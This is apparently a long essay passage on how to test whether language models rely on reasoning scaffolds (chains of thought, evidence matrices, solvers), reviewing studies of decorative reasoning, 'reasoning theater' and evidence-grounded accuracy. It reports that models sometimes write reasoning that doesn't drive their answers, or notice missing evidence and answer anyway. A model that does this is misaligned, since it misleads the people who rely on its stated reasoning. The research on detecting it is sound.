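- The probability of necessity is the chance that a right answer would become wrong if someone corrupted one step and the model rewrote everything after it.

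These definitions work well for finding short, correct solutions. On grade-school mathematics, Yu and colleagues cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0 without losing accuracy. But a scaffold can also lead a model to a wrong conclusion, and a test of reliance should detect that. Zhao and colleagues' score detects this because it measures confidence in the model's answer whether or not it is correct.

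About 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on the MATH problems were decorative, as were nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. A few steps had most of the influence. When a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 worked on competition problems, its steps had an average influence score of around 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Most decorative steps were calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. Decorative steps alternated with ones the model used, so a reader couldn't find the important part by skipping to the end.

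Removing steps gave some support for the score. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps was removed, but lost accuracy quickly when the highest-scoring steps were removed. The team also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened reasoning. The model's average output on MATH fell from 732 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 488, with no loss of accuracy. The paper reports this one-third reduction as 66%, which is roughly the share that remained.

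Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added the difference to steps that a model wasn't using. When a model had written a correct check of its work but still based its answer on an earlier error, this adjustment fixed up to about half of the answers. This suggests that the score reflects a real difference in how the model processes a step, though the team doesn't claim that the score captures every route to an answer.

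### The point of commitment

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, asked when a model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning short after every sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. The point of commitment is the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence:

rise at sentence i = confidence after sentence i − confidence after sentence i − 1

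Confidence in the final answer usually rose suddenly. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before that rise, the model sometimes became fairly confident in another answer and then dropped it. Afterwards, it often kept expressing doubts and rechecking its work, but its confidence in the final answer hardly changed.

The timing depended mainly on the model. Across four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, gpt-oss-20b committed to an answer 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, and Gemma 4 did so 13% to 23% of the way through. These figures come from questions that the models got wrong without reasoning. On easier questions, a model may have settled on its answer before writing the first sentence.

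Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers before the point of commitment, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they corrupted numbers after it. When they corrupted 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. In the first condition, the researchers removed everything after the point of commitment, so the model had no later steps to help it recover. In the second, they left all the earlier reasoning intact. Heavy corruption of the later steps still changed 28% of answers, so the model was evidently using them. Later steps can therefore overturn an answer they contradict, even though they add little when they agree with it.

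The same method can show whether a model waits for its matrix. Under the ACH rule, the running totals for the original outage matrix are:

| After scoring | H1: attack | H2: faulty update | H3: hardware fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| E2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| E3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| E4 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

After two rows of the table, all three hypotheses are tied. If the model already names the faulty update then, as confidently as at the end, its conclusion didn't come from the ACH totals. It may still have weighed all four reports sensibly, since it read them before it started filling in the table.

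### Why harder tasks increase reliance

A model has little need for its written reasoning if it can work out the answer without it. If the task is too hard for that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so changing those results should change the answer. Researchers call such reasoning load-bearing.

Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition, varying the difficulty by giving models 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers to add. Reasoning changed the answer more often on longer sums and less often for larger models. Size had a similar effect on seven of the eight multiple-choice tasks, where a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

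In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in reasoning models. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity, and used another model to look for the answer in the text written so far. If the probe can identify the answer long before it appears in the text, the model's answer is already settled while its text still reads as undecided.

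They measured this by comparing how quickly the two predictions improved as the reasoning went on. A gap near 0 means the prediction from the text improved about as fast as the one from the model's internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Difficulty doesn't explain everything. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 0.227 even on the science questions, and Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the task. Zhao and colleagues also found fewer decorative steps in larger models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lanham's results, because the two teams measured different things. A large model may depend on its reasoning less often, yet include fewer decorative steps when it does reason.

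Test cases for a scaffold should be as hard as the real ones, because difficulty affects how much a model relies on the scaffold. A capable model can probably weigh four reports about an outage without a matrix, so a test on that case may find little reliance. With 60 reports, as in the battleship exercise, the model might have to depend on the matrix. A developer who moves to a stronger model should also repeat the test, because that model may be able to do the same task without the matrix.

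### False alarms

A model can use a structure and still keep its conclusion after an edit because it corrects the error. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. In the outage test, the model may detect that the reversed row contradicts the reports, restore the original scores without writing them out, and name H2. The experimenter would count this as ignoring the matrix, although the model had checked it against the reports.

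Some models state their corrections, and the experimenter can count those trials separately. To deal with unstated corrections, the experimenter can withhold the reports and give the model only the matrix. But the reports are the model's main alternative to relying on the matrix, so removing them tests whether the model can follow the scores rather than whether it normally does.

Redundancy causes a similar problem. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", because it can reach the answer in other ways. In a matrix, another row may support the same conclusion, as with the two monitoring logs. Changing both rows together would show whether the conclusion depends on what they have in common.

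Edits can also make a structure look more influential than it is. A model may change its answer only because the altered text is unlike anything it would write. Scalena and colleagues cut the reasoning short in their main experiment partly to avoid this problem, but they acknowledge that demanding an immediate answer may make a model commit to one sooner than it otherwise would.

The edit would be more natural if the model wrote it. The experimenter could ask the model to score a version of the case in which machines without the update also failed, then copy that row into the original matrix. The harmless edit to E4 is a further check, because confusion should affect the model's response to both edits.

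### From free reasoning to imposed forms

None of these experiments edited an evidence matrix that a model had filled in. Most used mathematics or multiple-choice questions, where changing a number has clear consequences. Scores in a matrix are judgments, and a model may reasonably discount one it disagrees with. Zhao and colleagues did find a similar pattern on common-sense questions, where a few steps were influential when another model rewrote them to be subtly wrong. This is some evidence that the results extend beyond arithmetic.

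Lanham and colleagues expect their tests to work on plans, subquestions and debates as well, because in each case the model writes earlier steps and then reads them, but how much the model relies on those steps may differ. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chains of thought with two ways of dividing a question into subquestions. Inserted errors changed the final answer most often when the model answered the subquestions separately, and least often with an ordinary chain of thought. An imposed structure can therefore influence the answer more than free reasoning does, at least when it controls what the model sees at each step.

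However, many current models write a long chain of thought before any visible output, including the first cell of a matrix. A model could therefore settle on an answer before it fills in any of the matrix. Editing the finished matrix would show whether the answer could still change, but not when the model first reached it. To find that out, the experimenter would have to cut the earlier reasoning short and ask for an answer before the model has scored anything.

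## Third test: change the evidence and see whether the conclusion follows

The second test can't detect a matrix whose scores were made to fit the model's initial hypothesis, because the conclusion still follows from those scores.

Models' judgments about evidence can depend on what they have already concluded. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models estimated how probable some evidence would be under each hypothesis and how probable each hypothesis was. Their estimates changed substantially depending on which they gave first, although the order doesn't affect how well evidence fits a hypothesis.

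In the third test, an experimenter changes the evidence and runs the whole scaffold again. The conclusion should change when the evidence for it disappears or reverses, and stay the same otherwise. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) calls this property evidence grounding.

### One question, four versions of the data

Zhang and Li tested AI agents that analyse biological data. One question asked which gene researchers had used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The agent received a file showing how active each gene was in each cell, and four options: PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The right answer is PECAM1.

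Before running the agents, they chose a statistic that shows which answer the data support. For this question, it was a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the option with the highest value wins. They then made three edited versions of the file:

- To leave the evidence intact, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the identifiers. The statistic still favours PECAM1.
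- To withdraw the evidence, they deleted PECAM1, so nobody can calculate its value.
- To reverse the evidence, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell. The statistic now favours PAX7.

They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also removed traces of the editing, because one agent had discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

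On the original data, the agents chose PECAM1 in all sixteen runs. After the deletion, they still chose it in all sixteen, though in three they reported that the data were insufficient to decide the question. After the swap, they switched to PAX7 in five runs and kept PECAM1 in eleven.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of cases in which an agent answers correctly on the original data, reacts when the evidence disappears, and follows the evidence when it reverses. Write a(O), a(W) and a(R) for its answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, c for the correct original answer, and c′ for the answer that the reversed data support:

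EGA = Pr[ a(O) = c and (a(W) ≠ a(O) or the agent flags W) and a(R) = c′ ]

Flagging W means stating that the data don't support an answer. A stricter version of the measure requires this statement, so changing the answer isn't enough.

The same comparison sorts the correct answers by how the agent probably reached them:

| Route | Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed | Runs on the tendon question |
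|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes its answer or flags the gap | Follows the data | 3 |
| Eliminated | Keeps its answer | Follows the data | 2 |
| Recalled | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | 11 |

On this question, the agents' accuracy is 100% and their EGA is 3/16 (19%). Elimination works because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can rule them out without measuring PECAM1. On other questions, some agents react to the withdrawal but not the reversal, or choose a third option after the reversal. These routes are patterns of behaviour, so calling an answer "recalled" means only that it fits what we'd expect from memory.

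Zhang and Li also prove that no single run can show whether an answer came from the evidence. Any record of an agent's analysis and answer could have come from either of two agents, one that would switch to PAX7 after the swap and one that would keep PECAM1. A grader who sees only the record has to give both agents the same grade. The same limit applies to a completed evidence matrix, however carefully someone reads it.

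### Accurate agents that didn't follow the data

The questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of individual cells. A single statistic could decide only 22 of its 193 questions, and in four of those the data didn't support the official answer, which left 18. Zhang and Li added four synthetic-data problems from GeneBench-Pro, a genetics benchmark.

They ran five models in three scaffolds, all of them agent loops with tools. Claude Code and Codex CLI are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Biomni is a biomedical agent with its own instructions, reference documents and tools. These are the results on the 18 questions, in percent:

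| Model and scaffold | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex CLI | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, Codex CLI | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Sonnet 5, Biomni | 100 | not tested | 67 | 39 |

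The three models in Claude Code averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but their EGA was only 41%. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, since shuffling the data changed answers no more often than running the same file twice. After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, these agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. When the evidence reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

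Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate model and had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't report that anything was missing. Under the strict measure, all six combinations fall to between 17% and 28%.

To test whether prior knowledge kept the models from changing their answers, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten questions. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data barely changed, so they could evidently do the analysis. With the names hidden, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%. Results improved less when evidence was withdrawn, because an agent could still check three coded genes, find that none fitted, and choose the missing one.

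On the synthetic problems, the models had little to remember. When the data were reversed, their answers changed as they should in 53% of cases. Two runs on identical data agreed about as often (47%). But even Opus 5.5 solved only 42% of these problems, so the main limit was the models' skill at the analysis.

Sonnet 5 is the only model that ran in two scaffolds. It followed reversed evidence more often and had a higher EGA in Biomni than in Claude Code. But it answered each question only once in Biomni, so its EGA of 39% comes from seven successes. At its Claude Code rate we would expect five or six, so the gap is no evidence of a real difference. Neither scaffold makes the model score the evidence against each hypothesis, so the study can't show whether an evidence matrix would help.

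### Noticing without acting

After Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, Opus 5.5 wrote that the gene wasn't in the dataset, then chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. In 35% of runs, the Claude agents reported that they couldn't answer the question from the withdrawn data, but in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. Noticing without acting is more specific than the unused evidence that Ríos-García and colleagues counted in agents' traces, because the agent has recognised that its evidence is insufficient.

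The format was partly responsible, since the agents had to choose one of the options. When Zhang and Li added the option "insufficient data", the agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never on intact data. Their benchmark credit in withdrawal runs fell from 77% to 31%. The new option made less difference in reversals, where the data do support an answer. In one reversal, Sonnet 5 found that a gene was most active in the eye's cone cells, decided that the data must be mislabelled, and answered "rods" from general knowledge.

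A simple scaffold doesn't necessarily prevent this. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had models judge factual claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. In one condition, the model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, much as a matrix would require. This reduced one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence for three of the four models. But GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence on the other side in 18 of the 27 cases where it still gave a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33.

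Some of those verdicts may be reasonable, because a model can list a minor objection and rightly give it little weight. Xu also relied on the dataset's labels for which claims had conflicting evidence, and didn't complete an independent check of them. Still, the instructions described conflicting evidence in detail, with three worked examples, which encouraged the models to use that verdict.

### AI judges that reward the original answer

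Developers often use another model to grade an agent's work. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol a condensed record of each run and the benchmark's original answer, without telling them that the data might have been edited. They then compared the grades of runs whose conclusions followed the reversed evidence with the grades of runs whose conclusions didn't. Counting ties as half, the runs that followed the evidence scored higher in 12% of comparisons with the Opus judge and 10% with the GPT judge. A judge with no preference would score them higher in 50%.

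That result is partly to be expected, because a judge with an outdated answer key has been told that following the evidence gives the wrong answer. The tests that withdrew evidence are more troubling, since the judge could read that the evidence was missing. In one test, Zhang and Li removed every sample of deep tooth decay from a dataset. An agent in each of the three scaffolds reported the gap but still gave the expected answer about deep decay. The Opus judge gave each agent 7 out of 10.

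It helped to tell the judges instead that matching the reference wasn't enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer. With that instruction, the scores of the three tooth-decay runs dropped to 3 out of 10, and runs that followed a reversal now outscored the others 83% of the time with the Opus judge and 73% with the GPT judge. Judges also don't always defer to a reference answer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges often ignored a wrong one.

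### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can also use its data but misunderstand why its result holds. In *Position*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulated particle detector and had them find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 got a result that held up where tested, but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted. Two Gemini 2.5 models did the same in 3 of 8 runs.

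In one run, the prompt contained a false claim about electrons. The agent checked the claim and rejected it, then defended its preferred measure with three statements that its own tables refuted. Evidently, an agent can be willing to correct someone else's error and still miss its own.

Eulig also tried a scaffold with five steps: plan the plots, run the simulation, refine the plots, challenge the conclusions, and base the final conclusions on specific results. Opus made the error in three of five runs without the scaffold and in none of five with it. With the scaffold, each of the two Gemini models made the error in one run. These numbers are very small, and the scaffold also told the agents which distances to test. Four of the five scaffolded Opus runs settled on a measure without explaining why it worked, so they gave no explanation that could be wrong.

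Eulig's proposed check also changes the evidence. Someone works out what the agent's explanation predicts in a situation the agent didn't use to support it, then looks at what happens there. In the outage case, an agent that blames the update should expect the machines to recover once someone removes the update. This check caught four of the seven errors. Catching the other three required knowing the right measure beforehand. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the runs, so we don't know how many new errors they would catch.

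### When keeping the old answer is rational

A biologist who opened a file in which PAX7 marked blood vessels would probably suspect the file. Suppose earlier research makes PECAM1 a better candidate than PAX7 by 1,000 to 1, and there is a 1% chance that someone has swapped the two columns. The strange pattern would appear almost certainly if PAX7 were the real marker, but only 1% of the time if PECAM1 were. Bayes' theorem gives:

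odds of PECAM1 = 1,000 × (0.01 / 1) = 10

PECAM1 is still about 91% likely, so keeping it is rational, yet EGA counts this as a failure. The wording strengthens the objection because the question is which gene a published study used, and editing a file doesn't change what the researchers did.

Hiding the gene names doesn't answer the objection, because a perfectly rational agent would also follow the data once it no longer knew which gene was which. The experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge kept the answers from changing, but not that the agents were wrong to use that knowledge.

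Other results are harder to defend as rational. An agent with good reasons to distrust a file should mention the conflict, but most runs that kept the original answer didn't. An agent should also be more willing to change its answer when the reversed result is biologically ordinary, such as a different mix of cell types. If the prior odds favor the old answer by only 3 to 1, the same 1% risk of a faulty file leaves it with a probability of about 3%. Yet the agents changed their answers to match such reversals in only 67% of runs, compared with 61% for all reversals.

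*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) tested the rational explanation more directly with abstract prediction tasks. After three anomalies, 14 models made only 9% to 43% of the shift that Bayes' theorem required. A learner that gave the new rule a prior probability of just 0.5% would have made over 80% of that shift, so a low prior can't explain the weak response.

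A better test would ask for probabilities as well as answers. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, recorded a model's probability for a biological hypothesis before it saw any evidence and again after each item. The weight it gave to an item is the change in its log odds:

weight = log[p after / (1 − p after)] − log[p before / (1 − p before)]

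In the PECAM1 example, a rational agent's odds fall from 1,000 to 10, while a stubborn agent's stay at 1,000. Both answer "PECAM1", even though the rational agent gave the evidence a great deal of weight and the stubborn agent gave it none.

By this measure, the models in the experiment all erred in the opposite direction, changing their probabilities too much. One small model without special training changed them by about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. The hypotheses concerned particular drugs, genes and cell lines, about which a model has probably learned much less than it has about textbook markers. So the same model could respond too little to evidence about familiar facts and too much to evidence about unfamiliar ones.

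### Testing a scaffold that reads documents

Many scaffolds work from reports rather than tables of numbers. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) adapts this test to written evidence, using 3,629 questions about news events. Each question has three passages of similar length: one supports the true answer, one supports a false answer, and one contains no answer. The model also answers without a passage, which shows what it can answer from training alone.

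Their results show that models shouldn't always follow a changed document. On events the models could already know about, one prompt told them to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline to answer. With this prompt, o4-mini adopted the planted false answer 87% of the time, compared with 34% under a prompt that let it use its own knowledge. Most of the newly adopted false answers replaced correct ones. Another prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's knowledge, restored at least 82% of the displaced answers in every model tested. An experimenter therefore has to decide which source should take priority and keep the instructions the same in every version.

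For the outage scaffold, the experimenter could prepare these versions of the reports:

| Version | Edit | Expected conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Rename the machines and reformat the reports | Faulty update |
| Withdrawn | Remove every statement about which machines failed | Undecided between update and hardware |
| Reversed | State that machines without the update failed too | Hardware fault |

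Because no simple statistic can verify these edits, several people who haven't seen the model's answers can score each version in advance, and the experimenter can discard any version they disagree on. The edits also have to be complete, because a summary that still mentions the original finding would give the model both the original and the edited finding.

Unlike a bare answer, a matrix helps to show where the process fails. When the evidence in E3 reverses, there are four possible results:

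| E3 scores | Conclusion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Changes | The model responded to the evidence, perhaps through the matrix |
| Change | Stays | The model noticed without acting |
| Stay | Stays | The model scored from prior belief or missed the edit |
| Stay | Changes | The model used the reports but bypassed the matrix |

In the first case, only the second test can show whether the change affected the conclusion through the matrix. In the third case, the experimenter can check whether the model can detect the edit at all by asking it in a new session what information the reports contain about E3.

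This test is still needed when the model has to cite a document for each score. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's answer into a passage that the answer hadn't cited, then ran the model again. On questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims, even though the original source was still available. In one case, it cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon for the claim that Heath Ledger played the Joker.

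Khan and Bhuyan also show why every edit needs an unedited comparison. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 100% without the planted words. If they had reported only the first figure, the planted words would have seemed to have a huge effect.

The model's own account isn't reliable either. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model credited the supplied passage in 98% of cases where the passage had influenced its answer, but also in 65% of cases where it hadn't.

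### Changing only the order

Rearranging the reports doesn't change the evidence, so it shouldn't affect the conclusion. But *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that a language model could reach different results when the same observations came in a different order, while a conventional statistical model always finished in the same state. Igoe and colleagues moved the same evidence to different positions and found that one of their trained models gave extra weight to early items, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 56%. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced this kind of bias.

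Four orders are enough to put each of the four outage reports in every position once: 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3. The experimenter should run each order several times and check whether conclusions differ more between orders than between runs of the same order. Row order doesn't affect how the ACH totals are calculated, so if the scores stay the same across orders but the conclusion changes, the model isn't following the totals. If the scores change too, order is affecting how the model scores the evidence.

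## Designs that calculate the conclusion from the structure

The surest way to make a conclusion depend on a structure is to have ordinary code calculate it instead of letting the model write it. The model fills in scores, formulas or probabilities, and the code applies a fixed rule to them, so changing an entry changes the result exactly as the rule requires. This design prevents the mismatch found among the UK analysts who used ACH, nine of whom reported a conclusion that their own matrix didn't support.

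It guarantees reliance, but not accuracy. The answer can only be as good as the entries, and the rule has to suit the problem.

### Totalling an evidence matrix

Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, turn ACH into a formula for forecasting, which they call EMR-ACH. The model first lists indicators, which are things whose appearance in the news would help to separate the hypotheses, such as military exercises along a border. It rates how strongly each indicator implies or counts against each hypothesis. It then reads ten news articles and scores, from 0 to 1, how clearly each article shows each indicator. Code calculates the rest:

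score of hypothesis k = Σᵢ Σⱼ dⱼ × Aᵢⱼ × Iⱼₖ

Here Iⱼₖ is the rating of indicator j for hypothesis k, and Aᵢⱼ is how clearly article i shows that indicator. The weight dⱼ measures diagnosticity as the variance of the indicator's ratings across the hypotheses. An indicator that fits every hypothesis equally well has a variance of 0 and doesn't affect the scores, so the formula automates a step that Heuer told analysts to do by hand. The conclusion is the hypothesis with the highest score.

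To apply this to the outage matrix, treat each item of evidence as an indicator that is fully present in one article, so that every A is 1. The ratings for E1 are −1, +2 and 0, with a mean of ⅓, and its weight is:

d = [(−1 − ⅓)² + (2 − ⅓)² + (0 − ⅓)²] / 3 ≈ 1.56

Multiplying each rating by the weight of its row gives:

| Evidence | Weight | H1: attack | H2: faulty update | H3: hardware fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
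| E1: the outage began minutes after an update | 1.56 | −1.56 | +3.11 | 0 |
| E2: logins from an unknown address | 2.00 | +4.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| E3: only updated machines failed | 2.89 | −2.89 | +5.78 | −5.78 |
| E4: no data left the network | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **−0.7** | **6.9** | **−7.8** |

The faulty update still ranks first under EMR-ACH. But the attack and the hardware fault, which tied at −3 under the ACH rule, are now about 7 points apart, mainly because EMR-ACH counts the logins as evidence for an attack. Without E3, the ACH rule leaves the update and the hardware fault tied for first place, while EMR-ACH puts the attack first, by 2.2 to 1.1. A developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing any results, to avoid picking whichever one gives the conclusion they prefer.

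The draft uses ratings from −1 to 1 instead of −2 to 2, which divides every score by eight and leaves the order unchanged. But doubling the ratings in only one row quadruples that row's weight, and because the weight multiplies the doubled ratings, the row counts eight times as much. The scores therefore depend heavily on how readily the model uses the extreme ratings, a weakness shared by the ACH rule.

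Aperstein and colleagues report no results for EMR-ACH. Their tables are marked as pending, but their conclusion already states that structured methods outperform free reasoning. They plan suitable comparisons with eight other methods that use the same model and articles, including a free chain of thought and a debate without a matrix. These comparisons matter because even the basic version of EMR-ACH makes about 30 model calls per question, while a direct answer takes one. For now, the nearest evidence is AuditForecast's lead over an ordinary search agent, though that lead may not come from AuditForecast's formula.

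### Translating a problem for a solver

In solver-based designs, the model translates the question into logical statements, and a solver works out the answer from them. A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying all the statements, or shows that none exist. *SATLM*, by Ye, Chen and colleagues, gives an example about five students who each visit one of three cities. The model turns "Sharon visits a different city than Paul" into visits(Sharon) ≠ visits(Paul) and translates the other conditions the same way. The solver then finds which of the offered answers must be true.

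SatLM and a similar design, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, both date from 2023. According to Ye and colleagues, the model in Faithful Chain-of-Thought plans the steps of the solution, and a program only carries them out. In SatLM, the solver both plans the steps and carries them out.

Ye and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the model wrote the formal statements but then solved them itself, in words. These are the percentages of right answers with a 2022 OpenAI model:

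| Task | Chain of thought | Formal statements, solved by the model | Formal statements, solved by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems with several equations | 46.5 | 54.5 | 69.4 |
| Grade-school word problems in general | 62.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| Puzzles about family relationships | 40.8 | 48.9 | 68.3 |

The hybrid is much like a placebo scaffold, because it keeps the structure but removes the calculation. Writing the statements raised accuracy by at most 8 points, and passing them to the solver raised it by another 8 to 19. This is good evidence that the calculation itself can improve accuracy, at least for a model that was weak by current standards.

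Stronger models have closed most of that gap on the usual benchmarks. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared the two approaches on three sets of logic problems, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a DeepSeek reasoning model. Both approaches scored close to 100%, and the average difference between them was below 1 point for every model. For two of the models, the solver did slightly worse.

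The solver's advantage returned on longer problems. Wang and colleagues generated problems that needed up to 17 steps of deduction. The two approaches were about equal up to 5 steps, but the solver led by 5 points at 6 to 9 steps, by 8 at 10 to 13, and by 14 at 14 to 17. Part of the lead may come from the prompts, since only the solver version included worked examples (three of them). The problems also used short, unambiguous sentences, which are easy to translate.

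*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on scheduling meetings, planning trips and solving logic puzzles. Having the model write a program to find the answer worked less well than having it answer directly in about two-thirds of the 24 combinations of model and task. The programs also failed more often as the number of constraints grew. This is surprising because extra constraints make the search for an answer much harder, but the program does that search, so the model only has more to translate into code.

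Most of the errors in meaning were constraints that the model had translated wrongly. In one meeting problem, the program contained 9:16 where it should have had 9:18. A solver can't detect such an error, so it returns a plan that satisfies the wrong constraint and gives no warning.

### Solving the problem before translating it

A reasoning model can also work out the answer in its chain of thought and then write a program that only prints it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,000 attempts by three open models that were told to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of the attempts, the model did at least some of the solving in its reasoning, and it usually reached a complete answer.

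Most of this work was redundant, because the program then calculated the answer again. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took some or all of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 of those only printed that answer without calculating anything.

When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed that answer was correct, while 32% of the 84 that did their own search were. But 37 of those 84 gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning. The model may have misread the problem once and carried the misreading into both the reasoning and the program.

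Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues had far more success replacing every name, time and place with a placeholder such as Person1 or T1, and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This cut the amount of text devoted to solving by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, though the margin of error just includes zero.

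The placeholder tests used two scheduling tasks, where the values separate cleanly from the structure. Evidence about an outage doesn't separate as cleanly, because a model can't judge whether "logins from an unknown address" suggest an attack if a placeholder hides what happened.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each event. Once someone enters what they have observed, software recalculates all the other probabilities.

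*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about a delayed journey. There is a 40% chance of heavy traffic, which on its own causes a delay 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of rain, which on its own causes one 60% of the time. If nothing else causes delays and the two causes act independently, a delay raises the probability of traffic from 40% to 57%. Learning that it rained lowers that probability to 52%, because the rain accounts for part of the delay. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people find it difficult. An evidence matrix can't represent this effect, because each row keeps its score whatever the other rows contain.

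The same researchers tested whether a network helps people with no background in Bayesian statistics. Fifty-nine people worked alone on three problems, using either a blank document or a version of a program called BARD that guides users through building a network. On the questions the problems explicitly asked, the BARD users earned 48% of the marks and the others earned 20%. The BARD users had also received 3.5 hours of training, compared with 1.5 hours for the others.

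BARD was designed for teams whose members work on the network separately before they see and discuss each other's versions. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 such teams with 58 individuals who used ordinary office software and had learned pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. The teams scored higher on all three problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. On the second part of a problem about explaining away, the teams averaged 9.8 points out of 16 and the individuals averaged 2.8.

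No experiment on ACH has found anything like this. But Korb and colleagues chose problems ideally suited to Bayesian networks and supplied the probabilities. No teams worked without BARD, so part of the lead may come from teamwork. About half the participants also dropped out over the five weeks. Still, the UK analysts also had exact figures and got no benefit from ACH, probably because a tally, unlike a Bayesian network, can't combine such figures correctly.

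Current language models need less help with the arithmetic than people do. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested them on problems much like the tribe task, with four possible answers and exact base rates. Models allowed to reason before answering picked the most probable option in 82% to 100% of cases. A formula would score 100%, so it would add little when the question supplies the numbers.

Usually the model has to estimate the numbers itself, and then calculating the conclusion can change it more. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, both models gave final probabilities that were consistently lower than Bayes' theorem implies from their own estimates, though the gaps were small compared with people's. Calculating the final probability from those estimates would remove the gaps, much as coherentization did for the UK analysts' probabilities, but it couldn't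 correct a bad estimate.

*ANCHOR* (2026) applies the approach to yes-or-no questions. A language model proposes the factors that bear on the question, and a Bayesian calculation combines them. The paper reports better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen closer to 70% of the time. It also recommends regularly auditing the factors and the links between them, because the calculation assumes both are correct.

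### Argument graphs

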